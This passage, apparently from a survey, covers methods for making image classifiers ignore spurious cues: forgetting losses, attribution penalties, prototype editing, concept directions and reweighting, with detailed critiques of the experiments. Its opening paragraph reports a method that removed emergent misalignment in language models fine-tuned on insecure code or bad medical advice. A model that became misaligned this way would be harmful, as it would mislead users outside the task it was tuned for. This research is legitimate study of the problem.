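In the insecure-code experiment, with a model of 32 billion parameters, GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance gained from ordinary fine-tuning. In a smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, it cut misalignment to about a fifth. In a third experiment, which used financial advice from right-leaning online discussions, it more than halved the model's political drift on unrelated topics. These results are based on the models' answers, which are stronger evidence than changes in their internal directions.

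### Forgetting in image generators

Researchers also use "forgetting" for image generators, where the aim is usually to stop a model from producing a particular artist's style, a person's face or sexual content. A typical loss trains the generator to respond to a prompt that names the concept as the original model would to a prompt without it. The loss succeeds if the concept no longer appears in the images, even when users rephrase the prompt. For a classifier, the loss succeeds if the concept no longer affects the prediction, though it can appear in the input as often as before. Stopping a generator from drawing blue squares is therefore not evidence that the same loss would make a classifier ignore them.

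## What the user has to supply

Every loss described so far requires a person to decide what the network should ignore. The person can express this decision as a mask, a rejected patch, a set of labelled examples or a rule.

| Feedback | What it asserts | Where it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | These pixels are irrelevant | One image | A cue that doesn't overlap the object |
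| Rejected patch | Anything like this patch is irrelevant | All images, for the chosen classes | A learned part that shows the cue |
| Example labels | These images have the cue and those do not | All images | Two groups that are otherwise alike |
| Rule | This property is irrelevant | All images | A network with a variable for the property |

The bird dataset has about 30 training photographs per species, so to cover every blue square on the auklets, the user has to draw about 30 masks or reject possibly only one patch. A user who supplies labels has to label each example but doesn't have to draw anything.

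Some methods reduce the amount of local feedback a user has to give. *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (2025) copies a user's correction of one image to other images that look similar. *Test-time selection for robust skin lesion analysis* (2023) can work with a single pair of marked points and no training. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) asks a person to accept or discard an altered version of an image, shown beside the original. One of its controls makes these choices at random, to check that any improvement comes from the feedback and not just from the extra images.

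A mask can also mark the region the network should use. *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2022) compared the two kinds of mask on small pictures of clothing with a square in one corner. When each class had its square in a fixed corner, accuracy was 88.0% without feedback, 86.2% with masks over the squares and 84.5% with masks over the clothing. Masks over the squares also gave the attribution maps that overlapped most with the clothing, so the paper recommends marking the cue. But both kinds of mask lowered accuracy, and the maps hardly highlighted the squares even without feedback, so there may have been little reliance on the squares to correct.

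### Rules and the CLEVR-Hans scenes

A mask can't separate a cue from an object when both occupy the same pixels. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) illustrates this with digits whose colour identifies them in the training images but not in the test images. A convolutional network scored 100% in training and 23% on the test set. Its attribution map highlighted the digit, as the map of a network that had learned the shapes would.

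For a harder test, they created CLEVR-Hans3, a collection of computer-generated scenes in three classes.

- Scenes in class 1 contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always gray in training, but its colour is random in the test scenes.
- Scenes in class 2 contain a small metal cube and a small sphere. The sphere is always metal in training, but can be metal or rubber in the test scenes.
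- Scenes in class 3 contain a large blue sphere and a small yellow one, and have no cue.

A convolutional network scored 99.6% on validation scenes with the cues and 70.3% on the test scenes. Masks over the relevant objects raised test accuracy only to 70.8%. The masks marked the correct cube but could not show that its colour was irrelevant.

Stammer and colleagues then used a network with two modules. The first turns a scene into a table of objects and their properties, such as shape, size, material and colour, and the second classifies the scene from that table. A rule that gray is irrelevant becomes a mask over the "gray" entry for every object in every scene, and Ross and colleagues' loss penalises gradients on those entries.

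This network scored 81.7% on the test scenes without feedback and 91.3% with feedback based on the full class rules. The single rule about gray raised accuracy on class 1 from 53.0% to 83.6%, but overall accuracy only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The classes are equal in size, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. The network may have begun to assign more scenes of every kind to class 1. The results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 8.4 points for class 1 and 6.5 points overall.

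A broader rule could do more damage. "Never use colour" would remove the gray cue, but also the colours that define class 3.

A user can state a rule in a few seconds, but only if the network already has a variable for the property the rule mentions. Stammer and colleagues used an object module already trained on scenes with labelled properties. Computer-generated scenes come with such labels, but someone would have to add them to photographs of birds. The researchers also simulated the feedback, so the experiment did not test whether users would think of the right rule.

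### An online experiment with bird photographs

Bontempelli and colleagues tested ProtoPDebug with real users and cues that occur naturally in photographs, such as sky, sea and branches. To choose the bird species, they trained ProtoPNets with and without the backgrounds and tested both on birds pasted onto other species' backgrounds. They kept the 20 species with the largest difference in F1 score and collected feedback on the five most affected, so the chosen species had more to gain than most.

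The network had two part-prototypes per species, and the program showed where each one activated on five photographs. In every round, ten new participants decided whether each highlighted patch covered part of the bird or only the background. They were native English speakers with no special training, recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific.

A patch counted as a cue if at least 80% of participants said it showed only background. A part-prototype passed if its patch from the photograph that activated it most was not a cue. All ten passed in the third round, after two corrections.

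| Round | Patches shown | Background, by at least 80% | Bird, by at least 80% | No such agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 19 | 73 | 5 |
| 2 | 74 | 6 | 63 | 5 |
| 3 | 78 | 3 | 73 | 2 |

The question was easy for participants, who took 6 seconds per image on average and agreed with one another 96% of the time. A bonus for matching other participants' answers may have raised agreement slightly.

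In the first round, the part-prototypes had learned branches for two species and sky for a third. After the correction, the network mostly avoided these cues but learned the sea for another species. Three patches still showed background in the last round. A part-prototype can pass and still respond to background in some photographs, because only the photograph that activates it most counts.

The average F1 score for the five species rose from 0.56 to 0.69. Most of the gain came from the yellow-bellied flycatcher and the green violetear, which each gained 0.26, while the other three gained between 0.01 and 0.06.

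Average attribution precision, the share of the strongest activation that falls on the bird, rose from 0.68 to 0.90. The ten values listed for the uncorrected network average 0.72, so the rise may be slightly smaller. The experiment compared the corrected network with one that received no feedback, so it does not show whether masks would have worked as well for the same effort.

### The cost of a round

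Ten part-prototypes with five images each require 50 judgements. At 6 seconds per judgement, one person takes 5 minutes. If ten people each make all 50 judgements, the total is 50 person-minutes.

The work actually took longer, because an activation can cover several separate areas and participants judged each area as its own patch. At 6 seconds per patch, ten people took about 97 person-minutes to judge the 97 patches in the first round. Bontempelli and colleagues report that participants spent 9 to 15 minutes per round, or 90 to 150 person-minutes for each group of ten.

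The task probably doesn't need ten people. They agreed so closely that one careful person would have given almost the same feedback, and could have judged all 249 patches in about 25 minutes.

The time the user spends grows with the number of part-prototypes. For all 200 species in the collection, with two part-prototypes each, three similar rounds would involve about 10,000 patches and take one person 17 hours. The same species have about 6,000 training photographs, so masking all of them would take as long at 10 seconds per photograph. Outlining a bird accurately probably takes longer than that, so rejecting patches is likely to be faster for this task than masking every photograph.

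### Switching off prototypes in PIP-Net

A user can correct PIP-Net, another part-prototype network, without an additional loss. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues, 2023) describes the network's last layer as a scoring sheet, in which each prototype found in an image adds points to one or more classes. A clinician can switch off an unwanted prototype so that it no longer adds points.

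In one dataset of skin lesion photographs, half of the images of benign lesions show a coloured calibration patch, but none of the images of malignant lesions do. The trained network used 119 prototypes, so a clinician would make at most 119 decisions rather than mask 19,190 training images.

Bontempelli and colleagues' objections to deleting part-prototypes apply here too, but deletion is less likely to leave PIP-Net with only poor ones. PIP-Net first learns its prototypes without labels, so a link between the cue and the label cannot affect them at that stage. The next stage adjusts the prototypes using labels, so the link could still affect them then.

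Inspecting the prototypes can also reveal faults in the data. Nauta and colleagues found a prototype that responded to casts and splints and counted as evidence of an ankle fracture. The X-rays showing casts and splints came from follow-up visits and should not have been in the dataset, so removing them corrects the problem in the data itself.

### Cues that are harder to notice or judge

The cost was low in the bird experiment because anyone could answer the question. Bontempelli and colleagues also tried ProtoPDebug on COVID-19 detection from chest X-rays, which are harder to judge. They judged the patches in their own laboratory, citing the high agreement on birds, but agreement about what is sky doesn't show that people would agree about which part of a lung matters.

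They simplified the task to two classes and rejected only obvious cues, such as areas outside the body or on the arms. The F1 score still rose from 0.26 to 0.54. They acknowledge that deciding which parts of the lungs are relevant would require a domain expert.

Nauta and colleagues needed such expertise for their ankle and hip X-rays. With help from a trauma surgeon, they compared the prototypes with medical literature and fracture classification standards, and found that most but not all of the locations were medically relevant. They describe masks drawn by physicians as expensive and often unfeasible. Having physicians judge prototypes is also expensive, but there are far fewer prototypes than images.

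Users also have to be able to recognise the learned parts. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes without a clear meaning, and adapts the prototypes to individual users. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) found that PIP-Net failed to learn usable predictors for most labels in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays that can each show several conditions. Users would therefore have no meaningful prototypes to judge for those labels.

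Part-prototype networks at least show users possible cues. A person who supplies example labels has to suspect a cue beforehand, and two recent methods could help them find one. *UNBOX* (2026) uses only a classifier's output probabilities to search for prompts whose generated images make the classifier most confident. The resulting images and words can reveal a cue, such as background vegetation for "daisy". *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) automatically finds attributes that often accompany a class, such as a computer mouse beside a laptop, and reports that removing them worked as well as or better than removing those people had identified. But a person still has to confirm that each attribute is a cue.

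### A reward model in place of the user

Researchers can train a second network to predict how people would rate part-prototypes, so that people don't have to rate every one. Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2024) do this with R3, described in *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*. They collected ratings from six crowd workers for each of 700 pairs of a part-prototype and a bird photograph. A score of 5 meant that more than 80% of the highlighted area was on the bird, and 1 meant that none of it was. Raters could add or subtract a point depending on how characteristic the highlighted body part was.

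The *reward model* learns a score $r$ from comparisons between rated examples. It models the probability that people prefer example $a$ to example $b$ as

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

The researchers used 500 ratings for training and 200 for testing. The model got 90% of the test comparisons right, but the researchers left out pairs of examples with nearly equal ratings, which are probably the hardest cases.

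R3 then changes a trained ProtoPNet in three steps.

1. **Reweighing** moves a part-prototype $p$ towards patches with high rewards. It maximises

$$\sum_i \frac{r(x_i, p)}{\lambda\lVert z_i-p\rVert^2+1}$$

where $x_i$ is a training image of the part-prototype's class, $z_i$ is the patch vector in that image closest to $p$, and $\lambda = 100$.

2. **Reselection** replaces part-prototypes that still have low rewards. Reweighing cannot do much for one that detects sky, because its closest patches also show sky. The program tries random patches from the same class until it finds one with a high enough average reward.

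3. **Retraining** uses the ordinary ProtoPNet loss to adapt the rest of the network to the new part-prototypes.

The first two steps greatly reduced accuracy. In one network it fell from 77.6% to 50.4%, and retraining then raised it to 79.6%. Final accuracy was 0.8 to 2.0 points above the original in five of the six networks and 0.3 points below it in the sixth. Average attribution precision rose from 73.2% to 86.8%. Retraining has no term to prevent the network from learning the cues again, but attribution precision did not fall during that step.

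The 700 pairs required 4,200 ratings, or seven hours of work if each took 6 seconds. Most of the networks had ten part-prototypes for each of 200 species, so judging five photographs per part-prototype would take 10,000 judgements each round from a single judge. Li and colleagues found that about 300 rated pairs would have been enough. However, most of the score depends on how much of the highlighted area is on the bird, which could be measured directly from outlines of the birds. The reward model may therefore have learned mainly to tell birds from backgrounds, and it would need new ratings for a task such as reading X-rays.

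### Vision-language models as annotators

In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) use a vision-language model to turn a description of each class into masks. An expert only has to write a short description for each class, such as what a handwritten 6 looks like.

1. It selects the training images on which the classifier is most certain, because cues tend to make predictions more confident.
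2. It computes an attribution map for each image and groups the areas that raise the predicted class's score into regions.
3. The vision-language model receives the image, the regions and the class description, and explains whether each region is relevant.
4. A language model turns each explanation into a yes or no. The irrelevant regions form the mask for the loss of Ross and colleagues.

The method was tested on knee X-rays with added hospital tags, which appeared on 50% of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones in the training set. Of the images selected in the first step, 56% had a tag, compared with 25% in a random sample. The table compares three OpenAI models as annotators. The worst group is the combination of diagnosis and tag on which the classifier had the lowest accuracy.

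| Annotator | Flagged regions that contained part of a tag | Gain in worst-group accuracy | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points | $0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points | $2.50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points | $1.25 |

Gains were larger with better annotations, as we would expect if the content of the masks mattered. But accuracy rose by 9 points even when most of the flagged regions contained no tag. A comparison with random masks, like the control Shrestha and colleagues used, would help explain this gain. The first column also excludes tags the model failed to flag.

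In a user study, 18 people with a data science background and some familiarity with medical imaging agreed with 88% of GPT-4o's choices of irrelevant regions. But Koebler and colleagues did not expect GPT-4o to decide which parts of the knee were medically relevant, and it flagged only the tags. This task is closer to what the lay participants did in the bird experiment than to what a radiologist does. Koebler and colleagues also note that experts may struggle to describe patterns they have learned to recognise by intuition.

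### Mistaken and hostile feedback

Wrong feedback does more damage when it covers more images. If a user mistakenly rejects a patch showing an auklet's beak, the forgetting loss pushes the auklet part-prototypes away from beaks in every photograph, whereas a mask mistakenly placed over the beak affects the attribution penalty for only one photograph.

The 80% vote in the bird experiment protects against careless rejections, since eight of the ten participants have to make the same mistake. It protects less well against missed cues, because three careless or hostile participants can keep a cue out of the forbidden set. Voting also doesn't help when participants share a misconception. Li and colleagues warn that people may penalise useful features that look odd to them, such as texture or contrast.

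Bontempelli and colleagues recommend accepting feedback only from trusted people, since a hostile annotator could corrupt the network. This limits the use of anonymous crowd workers, who made feedback easy to collect in the paper's experiment.

In *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023) point out that even well-meaning users can harm a model if they don't understand how it works. They recommend showing users the effect of their feedback and making changes easy to reverse. In ProtoPDebug, a user can delete a patch from the forbidden set, but the network keeps what it learned from that patch until someone trains it again or restores an earlier copy. In PIP-Net, a user who has switched off the wrong prototype can restore its weights, as long as the network has not been trained further.

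## Experiments that compare the two kinds of loss

Rejecting a few patches usually takes less work than drawing masks, but this is useful only if the correction works as well. Two sets of experiments compare a forgetting loss directly with an attribution penalty. Bontempelli and colleagues used part-prototype networks and bird photographs with coloured squares, while Dreyer and colleagues used ordinary image classifiers and four cues. In both sets, the methods differ in the feedback they receive as well as in the loss, so a better score doesn't by itself show that a method's loss is better.

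### Coloured squares on bird photographs

Bontempelli and colleagues used the first five species in the CUB200 collection, which are three albatrosses, the groove-billed ani and the crested auklet. They put a square at a random position on every training photograph of two albatross species and the auklet, using a different colour for each species. The training photographs of the other two species had no squares, and neither did the 132 test photographs. They rotated, skewed and sheared the 30 training photographs of each species to make 900.

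They then trained the same ProtoPNet in several ways, each time with two part-prototypes per species and the same frozen VGG-16 layers. The network trained on photographs without squares is the target, since it could not have learned the cue.

| Loss | Squares in training | Feedback | F1 score on the test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | None | The target |
| Ordinary | Yes | None | Well below the target |
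| With forgetting loss | Yes | One patch per colour, three in all | Matched the target |
| With IAIA-BL penalty | Yes | One mask per colour, three in all | No better than the ordinary loss |
| With IAIA-BL penalty | Yes | Masks on 5%, 20% or 100% of images | Better with more masks, but always below the target |

These are averages over 15 runs. All the networks scored nearly perfectly on the training photographs, so their scores differed only on photographs without the squares.

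The comparison between three patches and three masks mainly tests how widely each kind of feedback applies. Suppose each mask applies to all 30 altered copies of its photograph. The IAIA-BL penalty then acts on 90 of the 4,500 training images, while the ordinary loss still rewards the network for using the square in the other 2,610 images that have one. The forgetting loss acts directly on the part-prototypes, whichever photographs are in the current training step. The comparison supports the claim that a rejected patch is more useful than a mask, but it is weak evidence about which loss would be better with equal feedback.

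The version with masks on every image is more informative about the loss. It used a mask for each of the 150 original photographs, while the forgetting loss used only three patches, yet it still performed worse. A lack of feedback can't explain this result, so the remaining explanations are the form of the penalty and its weight.

#### The weight of the IAIA-BL penalty

Bontempelli and colleagues report results for a single IAIA-BL weight, 0.001, which Barnett and colleagues had also used. They write that other values "gave inconsistent results". According to their appendix, they tried 0.001, 0.01, 1 and 100 and kept the one with the best F1 score on the test set, averaged over three runs. Choosing the weight on the test set should favour IAIA-BL, but four values so far apart could easily miss a good one.

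A rough calculation shows how weak the penalty is at 0.001. Suppose a square covers 32 by 32 pixels and one part-prototype has a logarithmic activation of 2.40 on it. The square then adds

$$0.001 \times 2.40 \times 32 \approx 0.08$$

to the loss for that image. If ignoring the square would raise the ordinary loss by more than 0.08, the network does better by continuing to use it. The same activation on the forbidden patches of three species out of five gives a weighted forgetting loss of $100 \times 3 \times 2.40 / 5 = 144$, which no plausible saving in cross-entropy could outweigh.

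Raising the IAIA-BL weight also strengthens the penalty on the part-prototypes of other species, wherever they activate. With five species, there are eight of these for every image. If each had an activation of only 0.22 across a whole photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, together they would contribute about 390 before weighting, compared with 77 for the square. A larger weight would therefore mostly lower part-prototypes' activations across whole photographs of other species. That may be why larger weights didn't help reliably, though the experiment can't confirm it. A finer search over weights, with separate weights for the two halves of the penalty, would be a fairer test of penalising the marked pixels.

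#### Other limits of the bird experiment

The experiment used one architecture, five species and a very simple cue. All the feedback was available from the start of training, so the result shows that the forgetting loss can prevent a network from learning the squares. It is weaker evidence that the loss can remove a cue from a network that has already learned it.

In some runs, the corrected network also learned to use water, because water was not in the forbidden set. A mask that marks only the bird as relevant would have penalised the use of water too. An experiment with only one planted cue per species is unlikely to show this advantage of masks.

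### Repeated correction of an X-ray classifier

Bontempelli and colleagues also applied ProtoPDebug to the COVID-19 data that DeGrave and colleagues had assembled. They trained the network on 7,390 negative and 250 positive X-rays and tested it on 1,147 negative and 597 positive ones from other sources. The network's F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54 after three rounds of feedback from their own laboratory.

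This experiment did not test an attribution penalty, so it can't show whether rejecting patches works better than drawing masks. It also had no control network trained for equally long without feedback. In the last round the researchers cut the clustering and separation weights to a quarter and switched on the remembering loss, so several things changed besides the forbidden set. The rise in F1 is therefore evidence for the whole procedure rather than for the forgetting loss in particular.

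The scores are low. In the coloured-square experiment, the F1 score is an average over the classes. If it is calculated the same way here, a network that diagnosed COVID-19 in every test image would score 0.51 on the positive class and 0 on the negative class, for an average of 0.26. The uncorrected network also scored 0.26, and the paper reports that it predicted COVID-19 too often. Tossing a coin for each image would give about 0.49. On this reading, the correction turned a network that gave nearly everyone the same diagnosis into one that did slightly better than chance.

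### Concept directions against pixel masks

RR-ClArC, the penalty on a concept direction, works with any network whose internal activations are accessible. Dreyer and colleagues compared it with the loss of Ross and colleagues on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, using four cues. They planted three of them (the brightness, hidden message and timestamp described earlier), each in the training images of only one class. The fourth, a visible collar, occurs naturally in CelebA, where people with visible collars are less likely to have blond hair, the attribute the network predicts.

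The researchers fine-tuned every network for ten passes through the data and chose the penalty weights on validation images. For the three planted cues, every image in the biased test set contains the cue. The biased test set for CelebA consists of real photographs with collars. The table gives VGG-16's percentage accuracy on the clean test set, then on the biased one. It also includes P-ClArC, which projects the concept direction out of the activations.

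| Data and cue | Uncorrected | Attribution penalty | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, brightness | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 77.7 | 78.9 / 77.4 |
| Skin lesions, hidden message | 76.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 74.3 / 57.0 | 75.1 / 49.0 |
| ImageNet, timestamp | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 68.5 / 62.6 | 68.3 / 62.6 |
| CelebA, collar | 93.7 / 82.8 | 93.7 / 91.2 | 93.6 / 92.6 | 56.6 / 60.8 |

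RR-ClArC had the highest biased accuracy in all twelve combinations of dataset and architecture, tying with P-ClArC for VGG-16 on ImageNet. It didn't always restore all the accuracy lost to the cue. On the skin lesions, the cue lowered the uncorrected VGG-16's accuracy by about 41 points, of which RR-ClArC recovered 22 and the attribution penalty recovered 8.

RR-ClArC's advantage over the attribution penalty varied a lot with the cue. The next table gives this advantage in points of biased accuracy.

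| Cue | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 27.9 | 26.3 | 20.7 |
| Hidden message | 14.2 | 10.1 | 6.9 |
| Timestamp | 13.0 | 4.9 | 11.7 |
| Collar | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

#### Why masks fail for cues spread over the whole image

Dreyer and colleagues attribute the pattern to where the cue appears in the image. Brightness and the hidden message affect the whole image, so a mask for them also covers the bones or the lesion.

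A two-pixel image illustrates the problem. Suppose the output changes at a rate of 3 with the first pixel and 1 with the second. This gradient, $(3, 1)$, is the sum of $(2, 2)$, a response to overall brightness, and $(1, -1)$, a response to the contrast between the pixels. Brightness is the unwanted cue, and the network should use contrast instead. A mask over both pixels gives a penalty of $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$, of which 8 comes from brightness and 2 from contrast. Training can reduce this penalty by halving the gradient to $(1.5, 0.5)$, but the network still responds twice as strongly to brightness as to contrast. A penalty on the brightness direction alone would be 8, and training could eliminate it while leaving $(1, -1)$ unchanged. RR-ClArC penalizes a direction in the same way, but uses internal activations instead of pixels.

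For brightness with VGG-16, the attribution penalty changed neither accuracy, presumably because the penalty weight that did best on the validation images was too small to have any effect.

With the hidden message, full-image masks raised biased accuracy by 4.3 to 7.9 points. This may be because the message changes each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. A network needs large gradients to detect such a small change, and a penalty on all gradients discourages them. Brightening changes every pixel by more, so the network can respond to it with much smaller gradients. The gains for brightness were indeed smaller with VGG-16 (0 points) and ResNet-18 (1.6 points), but with EfficientNet-B0 they were about the same for both cues.

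#### The timestamp as an exception

The location of the cue does not seem to fully explain the difference between the two methods. If it did, they should do about equally well on the timestamp, which occupies a small area that the mask covers exactly. RR-ClArC's average advantage there was 9.9 points, almost the same as the 10.4 points for the hidden message. The collar was the only local cue on which the methods performed alike.

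Flat gradients could be part of the reason, since a photograph either has a timestamp or doesn't. RR-ClArC measures the response near the end of the network. In ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, little more than pooling and one linear layer follows that point, so the gradient is a better guide to the effect of the whole cue. But VGG-16 has more nonlinear layers after that point, and its gap was the largest of the three.

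The methods can also differ in which layers they train, since only RR-ClArC has to freeze the earlier ones. Training with the pixel penalty and the same layers frozen would show how much this difference affects the results.

#### Comparisons with similar feedback

For the planted cues, Dreyer and colleagues gave exact masks to the attribution penalty and labelled examples to RR-ClArC. For CelebA they had no masks, so they made them by mapping where each image activated the concept direction and keeping the areas above a threshold. Both methods therefore started from the same labels, and their results on this local cue differed by no more than 2 points. This comparison covers only one cue, so it's hard to say how general the result is.

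Comparing RR-ClArC with the two other ClArC methods comes closer to isolating the effect of the gradient penalty, since all three use the same concept direction. On CelebA, P-ClArC and A-ClArC both did worse than the attribution penalty with every architecture. With ResNet-18, for example, biased accuracy was 64.4% for P-ClArC, 62.9% for A-ClArC, 74.7% for the attribution penalty and 75.3% for RR-ClArC. A good concept direction is therefore not enough to beat pixel masks, because the result also depends on how the method uses the direction.

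P-ClArC's tie on ImageNet is impressive for a method that needs no fine-tuning, but its results were inconsistent. On the skin lesions with EfficientNet-B0, it lowered biased accuracy from 62.9% to 29.6%.

#### Training time

The attribution penalty was also the slowest method. It increased training time by 73%, compared with 20% for RR-ClArC. These figures don't include the time people spend on labels and masks.

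#### Limits of the comparison

Dreyer and colleagues developed RR-ClArC themselves, and the only attribution penalty in their comparison dates from 2017. Later versions can be much stronger. For example, Heo and colleagues combine the gradient penalty with worst-case changes to the masked pixels. Their method would probably have done better than the plain gradient penalty on the timestamp, but it would not have solved the problem with brightness, because a mask over the whole image would allow changes to the bones as well.

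### Reweighting and last-layer retraining

Some methods change only how much each training image counts, without using masks or concept directions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared RR-ClArC and P-ClArC with three alternatives but did not include an attribution penalty. Every correction started from the same trained ResNet-18, so differences in architecture or the initial network can't explain the results.

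Two of the alternatives group images by class and cue, so auklets with squares and auklets without them would be in separate groups.

- Group DRO gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest loss.
- Deep feature reweighting, or DFR, retrains only the last layer, on a set with equally many images from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers have already learned the right features and that the last layer gives them too little weight.

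The third alternative is CFKD, the method in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. It alters an image just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher judges whether the correct answer has changed too. For example, if a face still isn't smiling and only the watermark has become bolder, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. This gives the network examples in which the watermark appears without a smile.

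#### A test with very little data

Delzer and Bender used five image collections, including faces with watermarks and tissue samples whose colour depends on the hospital. In four of them, they limited the data to 800 training and 200 validation images and made the cue agree with the label 98% of the time in one or both classes. This left the smallest groups with 8 training and 2 validation images. The fifth collection, microscope images of ovarian follicles, already contained a cue in follicle size. Growing follicles tend to be larger, but the correct sign of growth is the number of cell layers.

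The explanation-based methods (CFKD, RR-ClArC and P-ClArC) generally did better than Group DRO and DFR, and CFKD improved networks most consistently. This is good evidence that penalising a concept direction can help when few images break the link between the cue and the label, but it doesn't show that reweighting is worse in general. With 8 images in the smallest group, a balanced set drawn from the training data has only 32 images, which is very few for DFR to retrain even one layer. Group DRO has a similar problem, since a network can memorise 8 images without learning anything from them. Delzer and Bender note that both Group DRO and DFR had already done well in studies with hundreds of images in the smallest groups.

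CFKD's lead also warrants some caution. Bender helped develop CFKD, so the study isn't an independent test of it. CFKD also receives more feedback than the other methods, because the teacher judges every altered image. In large experiments, an unbiased network can serve as the teacher, but someone correcting a real classifier either wouldn't have such a network or would use it instead of the faulty one.

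Attribution penalties are hard to apply to the follicles because the cue is the follicle's size, so a mask over the cue would also cover the cell layers. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* also points out that attribution maps can miss a network's sensitivity to geometric changes. A map that highlights the follicle looks right whether the network relies on the number of layers or on the follicle's size.

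#### Labels for the cue

RR-ClArC, P-ClArC, Group DRO and DFR need labels showing which images have the cue. Delzer and Bender ran each method twice, first with the true labels and then with labels from SpRAy, which sorts images into clusters with similar attribution maps. If the network uses the watermark for some faces and the mouth for others, the two kinds of map should form separate clusters. SpRAy worked poorly for complex cues and very small groups. For example, a person's gender affects many parts of a photograph, so the maps don't form clearly separate clusters. The results with true labels are therefore probably better than a user would get in practice.

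Small validation sets make it hard to choose settings for any method. Delzer and Bender decided when to stop training by averaging accuracy over the four groups of validation images. If a group has 2 images, getting one more of them right raises that average by 12.5 points, so a single photograph may account for the difference between two penalty weights. Attribution penalties and forgetting losses both have this problem whenever the user has few images without the cue.

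#### Changing a single weight

Correcting a network may not require further training on its original task. Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, treat the cue as a class. They copy the network, freeze everything except the last layer, and train the copy to recognise the cue. They then find the single connection that matters most for recognising the cue and change that connection's weight in the original network.

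Hakemi and colleagues report that their method performs as well as or better than leading methods, without labels for each group. They ran this evaluation themselves, so it needs independent confirmation. The method also lets the user reduce the effect of a cue without removing it completely, which is useful when the cue is weak but genuine evidence, as a sea background is when identifying a seagull.

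#### When the cue always goes with the label

Earlier benchmarks of correction methods gave mixed results, and Delzer and Bender point out that ordinary training sometimes did as well as these methods. A user might reasonably try reweighting or last-layer retraining first, because both are simple and work well with enough data.

Group DRO and DFR cannot be used for the auklets with blue squares, because they need images from every group and there are no auklets without squares. RR-ClArC cannot be used either, because it needs at least one class that has images both with and without the cue. Otherwise, its direction for the cue mixes the square with the bird. A forbidden patch or a set of masks can still be used, because both identify the square within the photographs that have it. The forgetting loss had its clearest success in the coloured-square experiment, which tested this situation with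 a square on every training photograph of three species.

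## The trade-off between forgetting a cue and keeping accuracy

Forgetting a cue can lower accuracy for three reasons. The cue may have been good evidence for the label, the correction may weaken useful features that the network represents in a similar way, or the penalty may be so strong that the network no longer fits the task. A user who forbids a cue accepts only the first of these losses, so it helps to work out its size before blaming the method for a drop in accuracy.

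### When the cue is good evidence

Suppose a task has two equally common classes. A legitimate feature indicates the correct class 80% of the time, and a cue does so 95% of the time in the training data. The feature and the cue are independent within each class.

The cue is right and the feature wrong with probability $0.95 \times 0.20 = 0.19$, and the reverse happens with probability $0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.04$. When the two disagree, the cue is therefore almost five times as likely to be right, so the best classifier always follows the cue. It scores 95%, compared with 80% for a classifier that ignores the cue.

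Forgetting the cue therefore lowers accuracy by 15 points for as long as the cue agrees with the label 95% of the time. If agreement falls to 50% after deployment, the classifier that follows the cue scores 50%, while the one that ignores it still scores 80%. Forgetting gives higher accuracy once agreement drops below 80%. If agreement will either stay at 95% or fall to 50%, keeping the cue gives higher expected accuracy only if the chance that it stays at 95% is above two thirds.

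Forgetting a cue lowers accuracy less when the legitimate evidence is better. With three independent features that are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote scores 89.6%. The best classifier that also uses the cue scores 96.8% under training conditions and 75.2% when the cue's agreement with the label falls to 50%. Forgetting the cue now lowers accuracy under training conditions by about 7 points instead of 15. The break-even point is still 80% agreement, because the cue affects the answer only when the features split two to one, and the majority is right in 80% of those cases.

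### When the cue adds no information

Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that forgetting a cue can raise the error even when the legitimate features already determine the label. They study linear regression without noise, with fewer training examples than features. Many sets of weights then fit the training data exactly, and they assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares. The cue is a fixed combination of the legitimate features, so it adds no information to them.

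In their simplest example, the label is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$ and the cue is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$.

- Without the cue, the smallest weights that fit are 2 on $z_1$ and 0 on $z_2$. The model predicts $2z_1$.
- With the cue, the model can put a weight of 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$, which lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. It predicts $z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$.

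The training example contains no information about the effect of $z_2$, but the model with the cue gives $z_2$ an implicit weight of $\alpha$. The true weight is 2. If $\alpha$ is also 2, the model with the cue is right, and removing the cue introduces an error. If $\alpha$ is −2, removing the cue halves the error.

For the general case, let $\theta$ and $\beta$ be the weights that produce the label and the cue from the legitimate features. Let $\Pi$ project onto the directions that the training examples cover, and let $\Sigma$ be the average of $zz^{\top}$ over the test data. The model gives the cue a weight of

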